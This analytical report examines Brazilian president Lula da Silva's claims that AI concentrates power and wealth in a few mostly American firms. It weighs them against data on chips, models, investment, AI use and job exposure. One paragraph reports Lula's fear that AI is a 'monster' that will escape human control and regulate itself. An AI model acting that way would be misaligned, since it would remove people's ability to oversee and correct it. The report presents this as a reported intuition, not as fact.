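# Lula da Silva's argument that AI will concentrate power and wealth in rich countries and firms

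## What Lula argues, in his own speeches

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the president of Brazil, argues that artificial intelligence is becoming the property of a few companies in a few countries. He says these companies take data from everyone else without a fair return, and that what they build with it gives them power over other countries' markets and politics. He wants each country to be able to make and enforce its own rules on technology, and governments to agree on common ones at the United Nations.

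Lula, a former metalworker and union leader, first became president in 2003 and won his fourth presidential election on 25 October 2026. Few leaders of middle-income countries have such a large audience. Brazil's president has been the first head of state to speak at the UN General Assembly's yearly debate since 1955, according to Terra's *Confira o discurso de Lula na ONU na íntegra* (2026). Lula opened the debate for the tenth time in September 2026, by his own count in *President Lula's full speech at the 81st UN General Assembly* (Lula da Silva and Fox, 2026). He also hosted the G20 group of large economies in 2024 and, in 2025, the BRICS, which began with Brazil, Russia, India and China and later added South Africa and others.

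Lula presents himself as a voice of the Global South, the political grouping of poorer and middle-income countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. He counts Brazil, India and China as part of it.

### Few firms, fewer countries

Lula made the argument briefly at the UN on 24 September 2024. In the official English transcript, *Speech by President Lula* (2024), he warned of "a true oligopoly of knowledge" in AI. (An oligopoly is a market with few sellers.) He also described an unprecedented concentration "in the hands of a small number of people and companies", based in an even smaller number of countries.

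Much of this is a factual claim that researchers can test. They can examine who owns the computing power (the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models), who makes the leading models, and where the investment goes. The obvious candidates for this concentration of power are the largest technology firms, known as big tech. They are mostly American and own cloud services and platforms as well as models.

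"Unprecedented" is harder to test, because Lula offered no comparison with earlier technologies such as railways and telegraph cables, which also had few owners in few countries. An oligopoly of "knowledge" is also harder to maintain than one of chips, which are scarce and individually owned, because knowledge spreads. When a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, anyone with enough hardware can run it. So the claim could be right about computing power but much weaker about models.

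Lula named no country, and China is hard to place in his argument. He counts it as part of the Global South, but it is also home to some of the strongest AI developers. China is on Brazil's side if the divide is between rich and poor countries, but not if it is between countries that own AI and countries that rent it. The 2024 sentence fits the divide over ownership better, while Lula's diplomatic ties fit the one between rich and poor.

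At the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025, Lula made the same point as a demand. D'Auria, in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, quotes him saying that AI must not become "a privilege for a handful of countries" or a tool of manipulation for millionaires. This is a judgement about fairness, so no measurement can refute it. One can agree with it but doubt that the danger is near, or accept that ownership is concentrated but not consider this unjust as long as everybody can buy the product cheaply.

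### Data without a fair return

The second step of Lula's argument concerns where AI's raw material comes from. He made it on 19 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. According to a report from the Indian agency ANI, carried by LatestLY, he said that citizens, companies and governments produce information, a small number of conglomerates appropriate it, and the societies it came from get no fair economic return. The wording is ANI's paraphrase, not a quotation, which is unfortunate because the argument relies heavily on this step. Concentration alone might only mean that some firms were better at something, but this step implies that their gains come partly at other people's expense.

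The step mixes fact and judgement. It is easy to establish that technology firms collect data across borders, and one can at least try to trace where the profits end up. But judging whether the return is "fair" requires a standard, and the ANI report contains none. A defender of the companies would answer that users get a return through search, translation and chatbots that cost them little or nothing. Free services to individuals would not fully meet Lula's reported complaint, which is about an *economic* return to whole societies. Assessing that return, however, requires an estimate of what one country's data adds to the value of a model, which is hard to make when a developer trains on text from all over the world.

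Lula makes much the same argument about minerals. In the text for a November 2026 summit of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, he said Brazil holds the world's second-largest reserves of critical minerals. *Lula defiende orden multipolar y cooperación en cumbre de Asean* (Sanabia, 2026) reports that he welcomed foreign investment in them but would not allow extraction that adds no value inside Brazil. Sanabia reports this separately from the passage on technology firms, so the parallel with data is an inference. It is a close parallel, though, because in both cases a country supplies the raw material, others do the profitable work, and the country buys back the finished product.

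Lula sees debt the same way. In his 2024 UN speech, he said African countries borrow at up to eight times the interest rate Germany pays. He called this "a reverse Marshall Plan" because the poorest finance the richest, whereas the original plan used American aid to help rebuild Europe after the Second World War. He seems to have applied to AI a view he already held of the world economy, though that does not make him wrong about AI.

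This charge is usually called digital colonialism, the claim that technology firms take data and resources from poorer countries as colonial powers took raw materials, and keep most of the value. The label fits Lula da Silva's argument, but in these speeches he discusses AI in terms of markets and power, though he may have applied the colonial label to it elsewhere. When he spoke of colonialism at the UN in 2024, he was talking about the UN itself. He called the lack of permanent Security Council seats for Latin America and Africa an "echo of domination from the colonial past", and recalled that several nations, mainly African, were under colonial rule when the organisation began.

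### From ownership to power

In New Delhi, Lula said that when a few control algorithms and digital infrastructure, "it is not innovation but domination". LatestLY also reports him saying that algorithms should not be seen as neutral code, because they are part of a power structure that can reinforce economic dominance if governments do not intervene. The routes to domination he named include autonomous weapons, the exploitation of labour, and AI-generated falsehoods that can distort elections. He also said that business models that depend on personal data and sensational content feed political radicalisation.

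These are causal claims, so evidence can count for or against each of them, but not all of them depend on concentration. A forger can make a fake video of a candidate with a free open-weight model or with a large American company's product, and spreading AI more widely might increase the number of forgers. The radicalisation claim does depend on concentration, because a few large platforms determine what hundreds of millions of people see.

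"Domination" also covers two different relationships. One is a firm's power over the people who use its products, which Americans may resent as much as Brazilians do. The other is one state's power over another through the firms it hosts, for instance by cutting off a service that a foreign government relies on. The argument about rich and poor countries depends on power between states, but the New Delhi reports contain much more about the power of firms over users.

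By September 2026 Lula was blaming people as well as structures. Brasil de Fato's *Na ONU, Lula critica bets e escala 6×1* (2026) quotes him in its headline as saying, in his UN speech of 22 September, that "techno-oligarchs" want neoliberalism without rules. Because the headline also mentions his criticism of online betting and the six-day working week, the phrase reads as an attack on the owners of technology companies in general, and is weaker evidence of his views on AI than the 2024 passage. His claim about their motives could be tested against what particular owners have lobbied for, but the headline names nobody.

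Lula gave the speech a month before an election, and Donald Trump, the American president, spoke directly after him. Pizarro (2026), in *Lula x Trump*, lists the regulation of AI among the subjects on which the two men's speeches differed, along with sovereignty, diplomacy and war. Lula's best-known line from the speech was that Brazil does not fit in anyone's backyard. Pizarro reads the line as aimed at Trump and useful to Lula's campaign.

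Lula kept to this theme after the election. In the ASEAN text of 15 November 2026, according to Sanabia, he criticised the concentration of technological power and argued that the interests of large companies cannot prevail over the sovereignty of states or the rights of citizens. Jornal de Brasília put it more bluntly in its headline, *Lula diz que concentração das big techs ameaça soberania dos países* (2026), or "Lula says big tech concentration threatens countries' sovereignty".

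Lula probably read that text aloud himself, though this is not quite certain, and it states his position either way. Moraes (2026) reports in *Rouquidão de Lula* that he had gone hoarse in Manila the day before and cancelled a statement to the press and a speech at a business forum. Journalists received a cancelled speech on paper instead, according to Burgos (2026) in *Lula cita herói da independência das Filipinas ao comentar sua reeleição*. The ASEAN session was not one of the cancelled events, and Agência Gov's *Lula nas Filipinas* (2026) still listed it for the next day. Sanabia, writing from Manila, reports that he addressed the meeting, and Jornal de Brasília calls it a speech, but The Rio Times' *Lula Text Says Big Tech Power Is a Threat* (2026) refers only to an address "text".

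### Rules at home and rules at the UN

A country needs digital sovereignty to resist foreign firms that have power over it. Digital sovereignty is a country's ability to make and enforce its own rules on data and technology, and to run essential systems without depending on foreign firms or governments. Lula's 2024 definition covered the legal half. He told the UN that sovereignty includes "the right to legislate, to adjudicate disputes, and to enforce rules" within a country's territory, including the digital environment. In the same passage, he said he wanted a state that would not let itself be intimidated by digital platforms "that believe they are above the law".

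The BRICS leaders went further in the declaration on AI that they signed in Rio in July 2025. In D'Auria's summary, each country should be free to write its own regulations and protect its data, and also to build its own research capacity, technological autonomy and digital economy. The second group of aims costs much more. A parliament with enough votes can pass an AI law quickly, but a country may depend so heavily on a service that its threats to switch it off are not very convincing, even if it has full legal authority to do so.

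In his UN speech of 23 September 2025, Lula answered the objection that regulation restricts free expression. According to Rev's transcript, he said its purpose was to deal online with what the law already forbids offline, and he accused its opponents of covering for hidden interests and sheltering crimes such as fraud and human trafficking. This is a decent answer where everyone agrees on what counts as a crime, but it helps less where they disagree, because digital sovereignty lets each state decide, including states that treat dissent as a crime.

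The wider subject of that speech was sovereignty, and Lula's complaint was about powerful governments as well as technology firms. UN News' *‘Our democracy is non-negotiable’, President Lula of Brazil tells General Assembly* (2025) quotes his warning that multilateralism, the practice of states settling things together, was at a "new crossroads". In the official Portuguese text, Lula (2025) told the Assembly that attacks on sovereignty, arbitrary sanctions and unilateral interventions were becoming the rule.

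The last step in Lula da Silva's argument moves from national rules to international ones. In 2024 he asked for "intergovernmental governance of Artificial Intelligence, in which all States have a seat". This is multilateral governance, in which states agree the rules between them. The main rival is multistakeholder governance, in which companies and civil groups take part alongside states. Lula's preference follows from his premise that a few companies hold too much power, since letting them help write the rules looks like a poor way to start reducing it. The Rio declaration is softer on this point. D’Auria reports that it gives a network of "relevant stakeholders" from developed and developing countries a part to play, each within its own role.

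He has repeated the demand at nearly every stop. Lula da Silva's *Discurso do presidente Lula na Cúpula Virtual do BRICS* (2025), delivered on 8 September, lists AI governance among the important decisions of the Rio summit. Two weeks later he tied the demand to the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly had approved in 2024. ANBA reports that in New Delhi he mentioned a Chinese initiative for an international AI organisation focused on developing countries, and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which grew out of the G7 group of rich democracies. But "none of these forums can replace the universality of the United Nations", he said. Notably, he mentioned the Chinese proposal and the G7's in the same sentence and rejected both as substitutes for the UN.

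Lula wants the UN to govern AI, but in September 2026 he said it had never had so little credibility. According to Lula da Silva and Fox, he called this the most critical moment for the UN since he first spoke there in 2003 and blamed the immobility of the Security Council. In the Portuguese text at Terra, he says the veto gave the great powers "the privilege of senselessness". He was equally critical of the Pact for the Future in 2024, two days after the General Assembly adopted it. He said its difficult approval showed a weakening capacity to negotiate, and that its limited scope was typical of a time when governments go round in circles among feasible commitments that achieve too little.

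His answer is to reform the UN first, or at least at the same time. In his 2024 speech, he called for a full review of the UN Charter, with a stronger General Assembly and a different Security Council, and said he had "no illusions" about how hard this would be against entrenched interests. His remedy for concentrated AI therefore depends on a reform that governments have failed to carry out for decades. Giving every state a seat would not by itself bind the states that matter most, because the General Assembly can generally only make recommendations, and the United States and China can each veto binding measures in the Security Council. One may still think the UN is the right place for AI rules on grounds of legitimacy, but the claim that those rules would loosen anyone's hold on AI has much less support.

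### What changed between 2023 and 2026

AI was not the headline subject when Lula returned to the UN in September 2023. Congresso em Foco's *Lula foca em questões ambientais e critica aventureiros de extrema direita* puts the environment first and his attack on far-right "adventurers" second. A year later he was making the main points of his AI argument, which have changed little since. He argues that ownership of AI is too concentrated, that states must be able to enforce their laws online, and that the UN should host the common rules. His November 2026 warning about sovereignty builds on his 2024 line about platforms that think themselves above the law.

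Lula's tone has changed more than his content. In 2024 he spoke of "asymmetries" that were consolidating, a phrase that names no one. By July 2025 he was speaking of millionaires holding a tool of manipulation, in February 2026 of domination, and in September of oligarchs with an agenda. Some of this sharpening may come from the sources, since the 2024 words are from a full official transcript, whereas newspapers picked the most quotable words of late 2026 for their headlines. The election must also account for some of it, but it cannot account for all of it, because the ASEAN text came three weeks after he had won.

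### The good he expects, and the "monster"

Lula does not oppose AI itself. In New Delhi he said that every major innovation has a "dual character". ANBA reports that he credited AI with higher industrial productivity, better public services and medicine, and more secure supplies of food and energy. The harms he named were hate speech, disinformation, child pornography and the killing of women. In 2024 he asked for an "emancipatory" AI that would also reflect the Global South and strengthen cultural diversity. His argument about concentration depends on AI being valuable, because being shut out of a useless technology would do little harm.

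On 25 June 2026, Lula voiced a different fear at a ceremony in Três Lagoas, Mato Grosso do Sul, where the oil company Petrobras was restarting work on a fertiliser plant. Emilio (2026), in *Lula alerta para risco da IA*, quotes him calling AI "a monster" that will escape human understanding and regulate itself. He said that AI would soon no longer need human beings, and that people would then have lost control of something they had made. He offered this as his intuition. He also said he preferred to deal with human intelligence, because an algorithm has no heart and does not reach out a hand to those in need.

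In his speeches on concentration, Lula complains that the people who control AI are too few and answer to too few. In Três Lagoas, he worries that nobody controls it, not even the companies. These fears are compatible, and someone might expect the first problem sooner and the second later, but they favor different policies. Building strong AI in Brazil, India and other countries would help if the danger is a handful of owners, but it may also create more chances for AI to escape its builders' control. Common rules could address both dangers, though a treaty that shares access to AI would look very different from one that limits what anybody may build. In his speeches, Lula mainly asks for the first kind.

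## Who owns AI and who uses it: the measurements

Figures on chips, leading models, money and users bear on Lula's claim that a few firms in a few countries own AI. Those on chips and money strongly support the claim, and those on models support it with a large exception for China. The figures on users complicate his argument, because AI has spread far beyond the countries that make it, and Brazilians use it a great deal.

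### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Companies do not publish full lists of their AI chips, so researchers have to estimate how many each company owns. One public estimate is *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch starts with the sales that Nvidia and other chip makers report, then assigns the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Because chips differ in computing power, it converts them all into one unit, the Nvidia H100 processor. A Google chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.

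Epoch AI finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The total American share must be higher, because the other 29% includes American owners such as Elon Musk's xAI as well as every Chinese company. Lula's word "oligopoly" is a fair way to describe who owns AI computing power.

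The estimate leaves out chips smuggled into China past American export controls. Including them would lower the American share somewhat. The estimate also credits computing power to whoever owns the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important AI developers, barely appear in it because they rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies. Google and Meta use a lot of this hardware to choose advertisements and posts, and Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing power probably isn't used for the most advanced models.

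An Oxford study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, looked at where the chips are, which the database does not cover. It took a census of the AI processors that public cloud services offer in each country. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises the result. A small number of countries, the "Compute North", host enough processors to develop AI. The "Compute South" has hardware suited mainly to running finished models, and the "Compute Desert" has no meaningful capacity.

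A census of public clouds misses chips that companies and governments keep for themselves, including those of Meta, which has no cloud business. It can also make a host country look stronger than it is. An American-owned data centre outside São Paulo would count as Brazilian capacity and be subject to Brazilian courts and taxes, but its owner would still decide who can use the chips.

### Who makes the leading models

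American organisations produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese organisations produced 30, according to The Next Web (2026), which took the figures from Stanford University's yearly AI Index. China's count had doubled in a year. The best American and Chinese models are also close in quality. The top American model led its Chinese rival by 2.7% in March 2026, and a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

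A count of notable models by country depends on which models its compilers consider notable. It gives a small model the same weight as a very large one, and credits each model to its developer's country even if half the team came from elsewhere. The 2.7% difference in overall score can hide a large difference on the hardest tasks.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that advanced model development and large-scale computing "remain concentrated in a small number of countries", which is almost what Lula told the UN. But two countries, with 50 and 30 notable models, are competing hard, and competition between sellers usually benefits buyers.

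### Who spends the money

The gap in private investment is much wider. The Next Web reports $285.9 billion for the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion for China, a ratio of 23 to 1. California alone received $218 billion. These figures exclude state funding, which probably matters more in China. They also exclude what large companies spend out of their own profits.

*Fortune*, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), reported planned capital spending for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet (Google's parent), about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, for a total of up to about $740 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud and platform companies would spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

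Brazil's national AI plan has a budget of about R$23 billion over four years, or $4.2 billion to $4.6 billion at exchange rates of R$5 to R$5.50 to the dollar. The four companies' $740 billion works out to just over $2 billion a day, so they spend the equivalent of Brazil's four-year budget in a little over two days.

Some of the companies' spending, especially Amazon's, goes on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. But even if only half went to AI, they would spend the equivalent of Brazil's R$23 billion on it in four or five days. A better objection to the comparison is that Brazil need not compete at this level. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing economies can gain most from "small AI", meaning cheap tools for particular tasks, adapted to local languages and needs. R$23 billion is a serious amount for that purpose, though not for training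 frontier models year after year.

*Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, is often cited on this point. One of its best-known figures is that 100 companies accounted for over 40% of the world's business spending on research and development in 2022. This figure covers research of every kind, so it shows that corporate research in general is concentrated in a few companies but is weak evidence about AI in particular.

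Spending on AI is also a poor predictor of who will end up richer. Google and Meta both credit AI with recent growth in their advertising businesses, so some of the spending is already earning a return. If the rest earns none, American shareholders will have paid for services that people in Brazil and elsewhere used cheaply, which is roughly the opposite of what Lula fears.

### Who uses AI

The widest comparison of use comes from Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period by adjusting anonymous usage data from its own systems for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The figures for 2025 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), those for early 2026 from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*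 (2026), and the latest from a Chinese news report on the following edition, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
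| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South as widening, and in percentage points it is. But AI use has grown at nearly the same rate in both, by about a quarter a year. People in the Global North were about 1.75 times as likely as people in the Global South to use AI in early 2025, and about 1.78 times as likely a year later.

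Most people who use AI probably live outside the rich world, even allowing for thin data on China. Average use worldwide in the second quarter was 18.8%, much closer to the South's 16.2% than to the North's 28.8%, which implies that about four fifths of working-age people live in the South. At 16.2% use, they make up roughly two thirds of all AI users. The South's share of people can be that large only if it includes China, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage of parts of China is thin.

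Lack of internet access explains much of the remaining gap. Microsoft estimates that 90.1% of people in the North have access, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI use in early 2026 by access gives about 31% of people online in the North and 23% in the South, which lowers the ratio from 1.8 to 1.3. Part of this drop comes from Microsoft's method, which uses internet access in its adjustments. But if the result is even roughly right, a lack of cables, electricity and schooling keeps more people from using AI than its owners do.

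For Brazil, a household survey is a better source than one company's usage data. Interviewers for the Brazilian research centre Cetic.br questioned 24,535 people in their homes between March and August 2025. Cetic.br's *50 million Brazilians already use AI, but potential benefits remain limited* (2025) reports that 32% of internet users aged ten or over had used generative AI. Microsoft's figures imply about the same share for internet users in the Global North, although the ages and dates differ.

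Newer surveys have similar findings. Santiago (2026), in *IA faz parte da rotina de mais da metade dos brasileiros*, reports that AI is part of the routine of more than half of Brazilians. Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil se destaca no uso de inteligência artificial, aponta pesquisa* (2026) cites a survey by Ipsos and Google that puts AI use in Brazil above the world average. Brazilian use also seems fairly advanced. Neves (2026), in *Brasil supera EUA, Japão e Índia no uso avançado de inteligência artificial*, reports a Microsoft study in which 27% of Brazilian users applied AI to complex tasks, against an average of 16% across ten countries. Google and Microsoft have products to sell in Brazil, so the Cetic.br survey deserves more weight than theirs.

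It also found a divide within Brazil that is larger than the one between North and South. In class A, the richest group, 69% of internet users had used generative AI, against 16% in the two poorest classes. Among people with a mobile phone, 39% had run out of data at least once in the previous three months. The gap in access to AI between rich and poor Brazilians may be wider than the gap between Brazil and the United States, and breaking up chip ownership would do little to narrow it.

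### Free models from China

Chinese open-weight models are the best evidence against the idea that a few owners can keep AI to themselves. Epoch AI estimates that they have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, and compares the difference in ability to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A school or a small firm would hardly notice this gap, but a bank might if its attackers were using the newest model.

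These models also limit what the leaders can charge. To charge for a model, a company has to offer something better than what anyone could download for free a few months later. In 2025, DeepSeek gave away a chatbot as well as its model's weights. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, and that use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Microsoft attributes this to the chatbot being free, so users don't need a credit card, and to promotion through partners such as the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

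Open-weight models still need chips to run on, however, and the large American cloud companies rent out access to them too. A Brazilian firm can choose a Chinese model and still pay Amazon to run it. Nobody can take back published weights, but the developer can keep the next version private, and the published model will soon fall behind newer ones.

### How wide use and narrow ownership fit together

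Many people can use AI even if few people own it. Wide use and concentrated ownership have different consequences for wealth and for power, but Lula tends not to distinguish between these consequences.

If each of Brazil's 50 million users in the Cetic.br survey paid a foreign company $5 a month, Brazil would send $3 billion a year abroad. Brazil would still gain overall if the tools saved each user more than $5 worth of time a month. But the company would collect from users in every country, while each user would gain only a little, so its owners could grow richer much faster than Brazil. The gap between them would then widen without anyone becoming poorer. The figures on use fit this weaker charge better than the charge that foreign companies take value without a fair return. The size of the owners' share depends on competition, especially from the free Chinese models.

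A foreign government or company has more power over a country whose offices and hospitals rely on its AI. Heavy use in Brazil therefore weakens Lula's complaint that AI is a privilege of the few, but it gives him more reason to worry about sovereignty. An open-weight model helps if the country can run it on hardware that no outsider can switch off, but ownership is most concentrated in chips.

### Forecasts of the gap between countries

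UNCTAD expects the world market for AI to grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033, which would require average growth of about 38% a year. The forecast covers the market's total size but not how it will be divided.

In an International Monetary Fund study, *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) modelled the world economy using three factors: how much of each country's work AI can affect, how prepared the country is, and how easily it can get the necessary data and technology. They found that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not close it.

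Rich countries do well on all three inputs, so the forecast of a growing gap is not surprising. The size of the gap depends on how long their advantages last. Access is the most doubtful input, because free models now quickly follow the best ones. The study mainly compares advanced economies with low-income countries, so it is of little use for Brazil, which is neither. The forecast supports Lula's expectation that the gap will grow, but two of its three causes, the kind of work people do and how prepared they are, have little to do with who owns AI.

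### Rich countries, or two powers and everyone else?

Income predicts use fairly well. The top 25 economies in Microsoft's ranking of AI use for early 2026 are all high-income, led by the United Arab Emirates at 70.1% and Singapore at 63.4%. The United States ranked only 21st, at 31.3%, so ownership and use differ even among high-income economies.

A country's income is a poor guide to how much of the AI industry it owns. Norway, Ireland and France are rich, and their people use AI more than Americans do, but in chips and models these countries are closer to Brazil than to the United States. China is a middle-income country and clearly the second AI power. Lula's complaint is mainly about the owners of AI, so "two countries" would be more accurate than "rich countries", which describes the heaviest users.

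China is close to the United States in AI models but behind in computing power, most of which five American companies own. Chinese firms have also relied partly on chips that Nvidia and AMD designed to stay within American export limits. A Chinese company can therefore be a dominant supplier to Africa while depending on US export policy for some of its hardware.

Lula's possible allies include France and other European countries that also rent most of their AI, and Stanford HAI finds that more and more governments want AI capacity of their own. Brazil can choose between American and Chinese models, so it can bargain with suppliers. But a ministry that switches from an American online service to a Chinese one still depends on a foreign company. It would become more independent only by running the model itself.

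## Jobs and workers: what Lula fears and what labour studies find

Lula makes three claims about AI and work that he rarely separates: AI will destroy jobs, its owners will keep the gains, and poorer countries will end up with the worst work. Studies of people who label data for AI firms support the last claim fairly well. The evidence on who keeps the gains is mixed, and clear signs of job losses have so far appeared in only a few occupations.

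### What Lula has said about work

Lula worried about digital platforms and labour law before he said much about AI. At the UN on 19 September 2023, he said apps and platforms must not abolish the labour laws that workers had fought for.

He went further on 13 June 2024 in Geneva, at the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, unions and employers agree labour standards. In the official text, *President Lula's statement during the launch of the Global Coalition* (Lula da Silva, 2024), he complained that wages had not kept up with productivity. He wanted AI's benefits to reach everyone, "not just the same countries that always get the better part". He said that technology had broadened humanity's horizons in earlier industrial revolutions, but that "it was the workers' struggle that disciplined and democratized" its use. He does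 not predict in the text that AI will cause mass unemployment.

He seems to have added to the script. Brasil de Fato's *At the ILO, Lula advocates taxing the super-rich* (2024) quotes him calling for a "Global South's AI project", a phrase missing from the official text. He also met the ILO's head, Gilbert Houngbo, that day and proposed that the agency give substantial attention to AI's effect on work, according to the Government of Brazil (2024).

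Lula's "monster" warning in Três Lagoas is probably the prominent remark that comes closest to predicting job destruction, but in Emilio's account he was talking about loss of control, not jobs.

During the 2026 election campaign he talked more about pay and hours. On 5 September he said he wanted AI in Portuguese and did not want to depend on China or the United States. He added that thinking about the future meant raising the minimum wage faster than inflation, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula* (2026). Judging by the Brasil de Fato headline, he criticised both the six-day working week and "techno-oligarchs" in his UN speech of 22 September. In October he said business warnings that shorter hours could cause an economic crisis were "lies", as Grandi (2026) reports in *Lula critica setor produtivo por ser contra fim da escala 6x1*.

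Shortening the six-day week without cutting pay is one way to give workers a share of higher productivity, as time instead of money. But the case for it doesn't depend on AI.

### How many jobs AI could affect

Estimates of future job losses usually start from job exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or assist with. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) presents the ILO's current exposure index. The researchers began with nearly 30,000 tasks listed in Poland's official classification of occupations and asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks. Experts reviewed the workers' scores, and an AI model trained on the results then scored the tasks of occupations worldwide.

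Each occupation gets an average score and a measure of how much the scores vary between its tasks. A data-entry clerk might score high on nearly every task, putting the job in the top category. A teacher might score high on writing worksheets and very low on keeping order in a classroom, so AI could take over part of the job without coming close to replacing the teacher. The researchers then used employment statistics to count the people in each occupation.

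"Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure", a 2025 paper from the International Labour Organization, found that one worker in four has a job with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% of the world's workers are in the highest exposure category. Clerks are the most exposed group. Women are about twice as likely as men to be in the highest category (4.7% against 2.4%), largely because they do more of the world's clerical work.

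Jobs in rich countries are more exposed to AI. In the ILO index, 34% of workers in high-income countries have some exposure, against 11% in low-income countries. In the International Monetary Fund study *Gen-AI*, Cazzaniga and colleagues (2024) used a different method and got much higher figures, with about 60% of jobs exposed in advanced economies, 40% in emerging ones and 26% in low-income countries. The levels depend heavily on how exposure is defined, but the order is the same. Poorer countries have more farm labourers and street vendors, and AI can do little of their work.

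If exposure led mainly to job losses, rich countries would lose the most, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Lula's argument. But exposure also includes jobs that AI could make more productive, and rich countries have more of those too. On these figures, poorer countries could avoid much of the disruption and still fall further behind.

The best study of Brazil's region is *Buffer or Bottleneck?* by Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta (2024), a joint ILO and World Bank paper. It combines an earlier version of the ILO index with household surveys from across Latin America and the Caribbean.

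| Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean | Share or number |
|---|---|
| Exposed to generative AI in some way | 26% to 38% of jobs |
| Open to full automation | 2% to 5% of jobs |
| Open to improvement by AI | 8% to 14% of jobs |
| Open to improvement, but held back by poor digital access | nearly half of the jobs in the row above, about 17 million |

Most of the other exposed jobs could be either automated or improved. The last row is the most useful for judging Lula's argument. A worker who doesn't use a computer at work can't gain much from AI, even if the model is free. Poor access may also delay automation, which is why the title mentions a buffer, but people in jobs open to automation tend to be online already. The region may therefore get most of the losses without delay and only about half of the gains.

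In Geneva, Lula dwelt on the 2 billion people in informal jobs, meaning jobs without contracts or social security, and on the almost 215 million who work and still live in extreme poverty. But in Latin America, exposure to AI is highest among educated, better-paid city workers in formal jobs, especially in finance, insurance and public administration. AI threatens a bank clerk in São Paulo more directly than a woman selling food outside the bank. She could still suffer if the bank's clerks lose their jobs and stop buying lunch from her, or start selling food themselves.

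We can't tell from an exposure figure whether an employer will replace anyone, whether customers will want more of a service once it gets cheaper, or what new jobs will appear. The employer's decision depends partly on wages, and a firm saves less by automating a Brazilian clerk's job than an American's. The scores also go out of date quickly. AI agents have improved a great deal since the ILO's researchers collected theirs, so a 2025 index probably understates what AI can do now.

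### Where employment has already fallen

Call centres are a good place to look for actual job losses, because chatbots do similar work and many of the jobs are in poorer countries. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide employment had fallen 5.3% since its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left their jobs found others in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

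The Philippines, one of the world's largest suppliers of call centre work, seems to be an exception. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (*The Straits Times*, November 2026) reports the industry association's figure that contact centre and business process firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, growth of roughly 3% in an industry that employs nearly two million people.

Both figures can be right. Employment can fall worldwide while one country gains, particularly if companies under pressure to cut costs move their remaining human agents somewhere cheaper. The Philippine figure also includes accounting, software and other office services, and comes from an association that wants to reassure clients and investors. Revelio relies heavily on online professional profiles, which probably cover American workers better than Filipino ones. A fall of 5.3% in almost three years is a real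 change after a decade of growth, but much slower than the collapse many people expected.

Young workers may be losing out first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied the payroll records of millions of American workers. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Interest rates rose and technology hiring slumped at about the same time. The researchers tried to remove these effects by comparing workers within the same firm, but some of the decline could still have other causes.

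Brazil as a whole showed no such damage by the end of 2025. IBGE, the national statistics office, put unemployment at 5.2% in the three months to November, the lowest rate since the series began in 2012. Tens of millions of Brazilians were already using AI. The low rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was already destroying Brazilian jobs on a large scale. However, losses in one occupation may not show up in a national rate, and a laid-off clerk who now drives for an app counts as employed.

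### Who gets the gains

Lula's complaint in Geneva about wages and productivity has decent support, although AI isn't the main cause of the problem. The ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2024) found that the share of the world's income going to workers rather than owners of capital fell by 1.6 percentage points between 2004 and 2024. Nearly 40% of the fall came during the pandemic years of 2020 to 2022, and the share was roughly flat after that, so most of the decline happened before ChatGPT was released.

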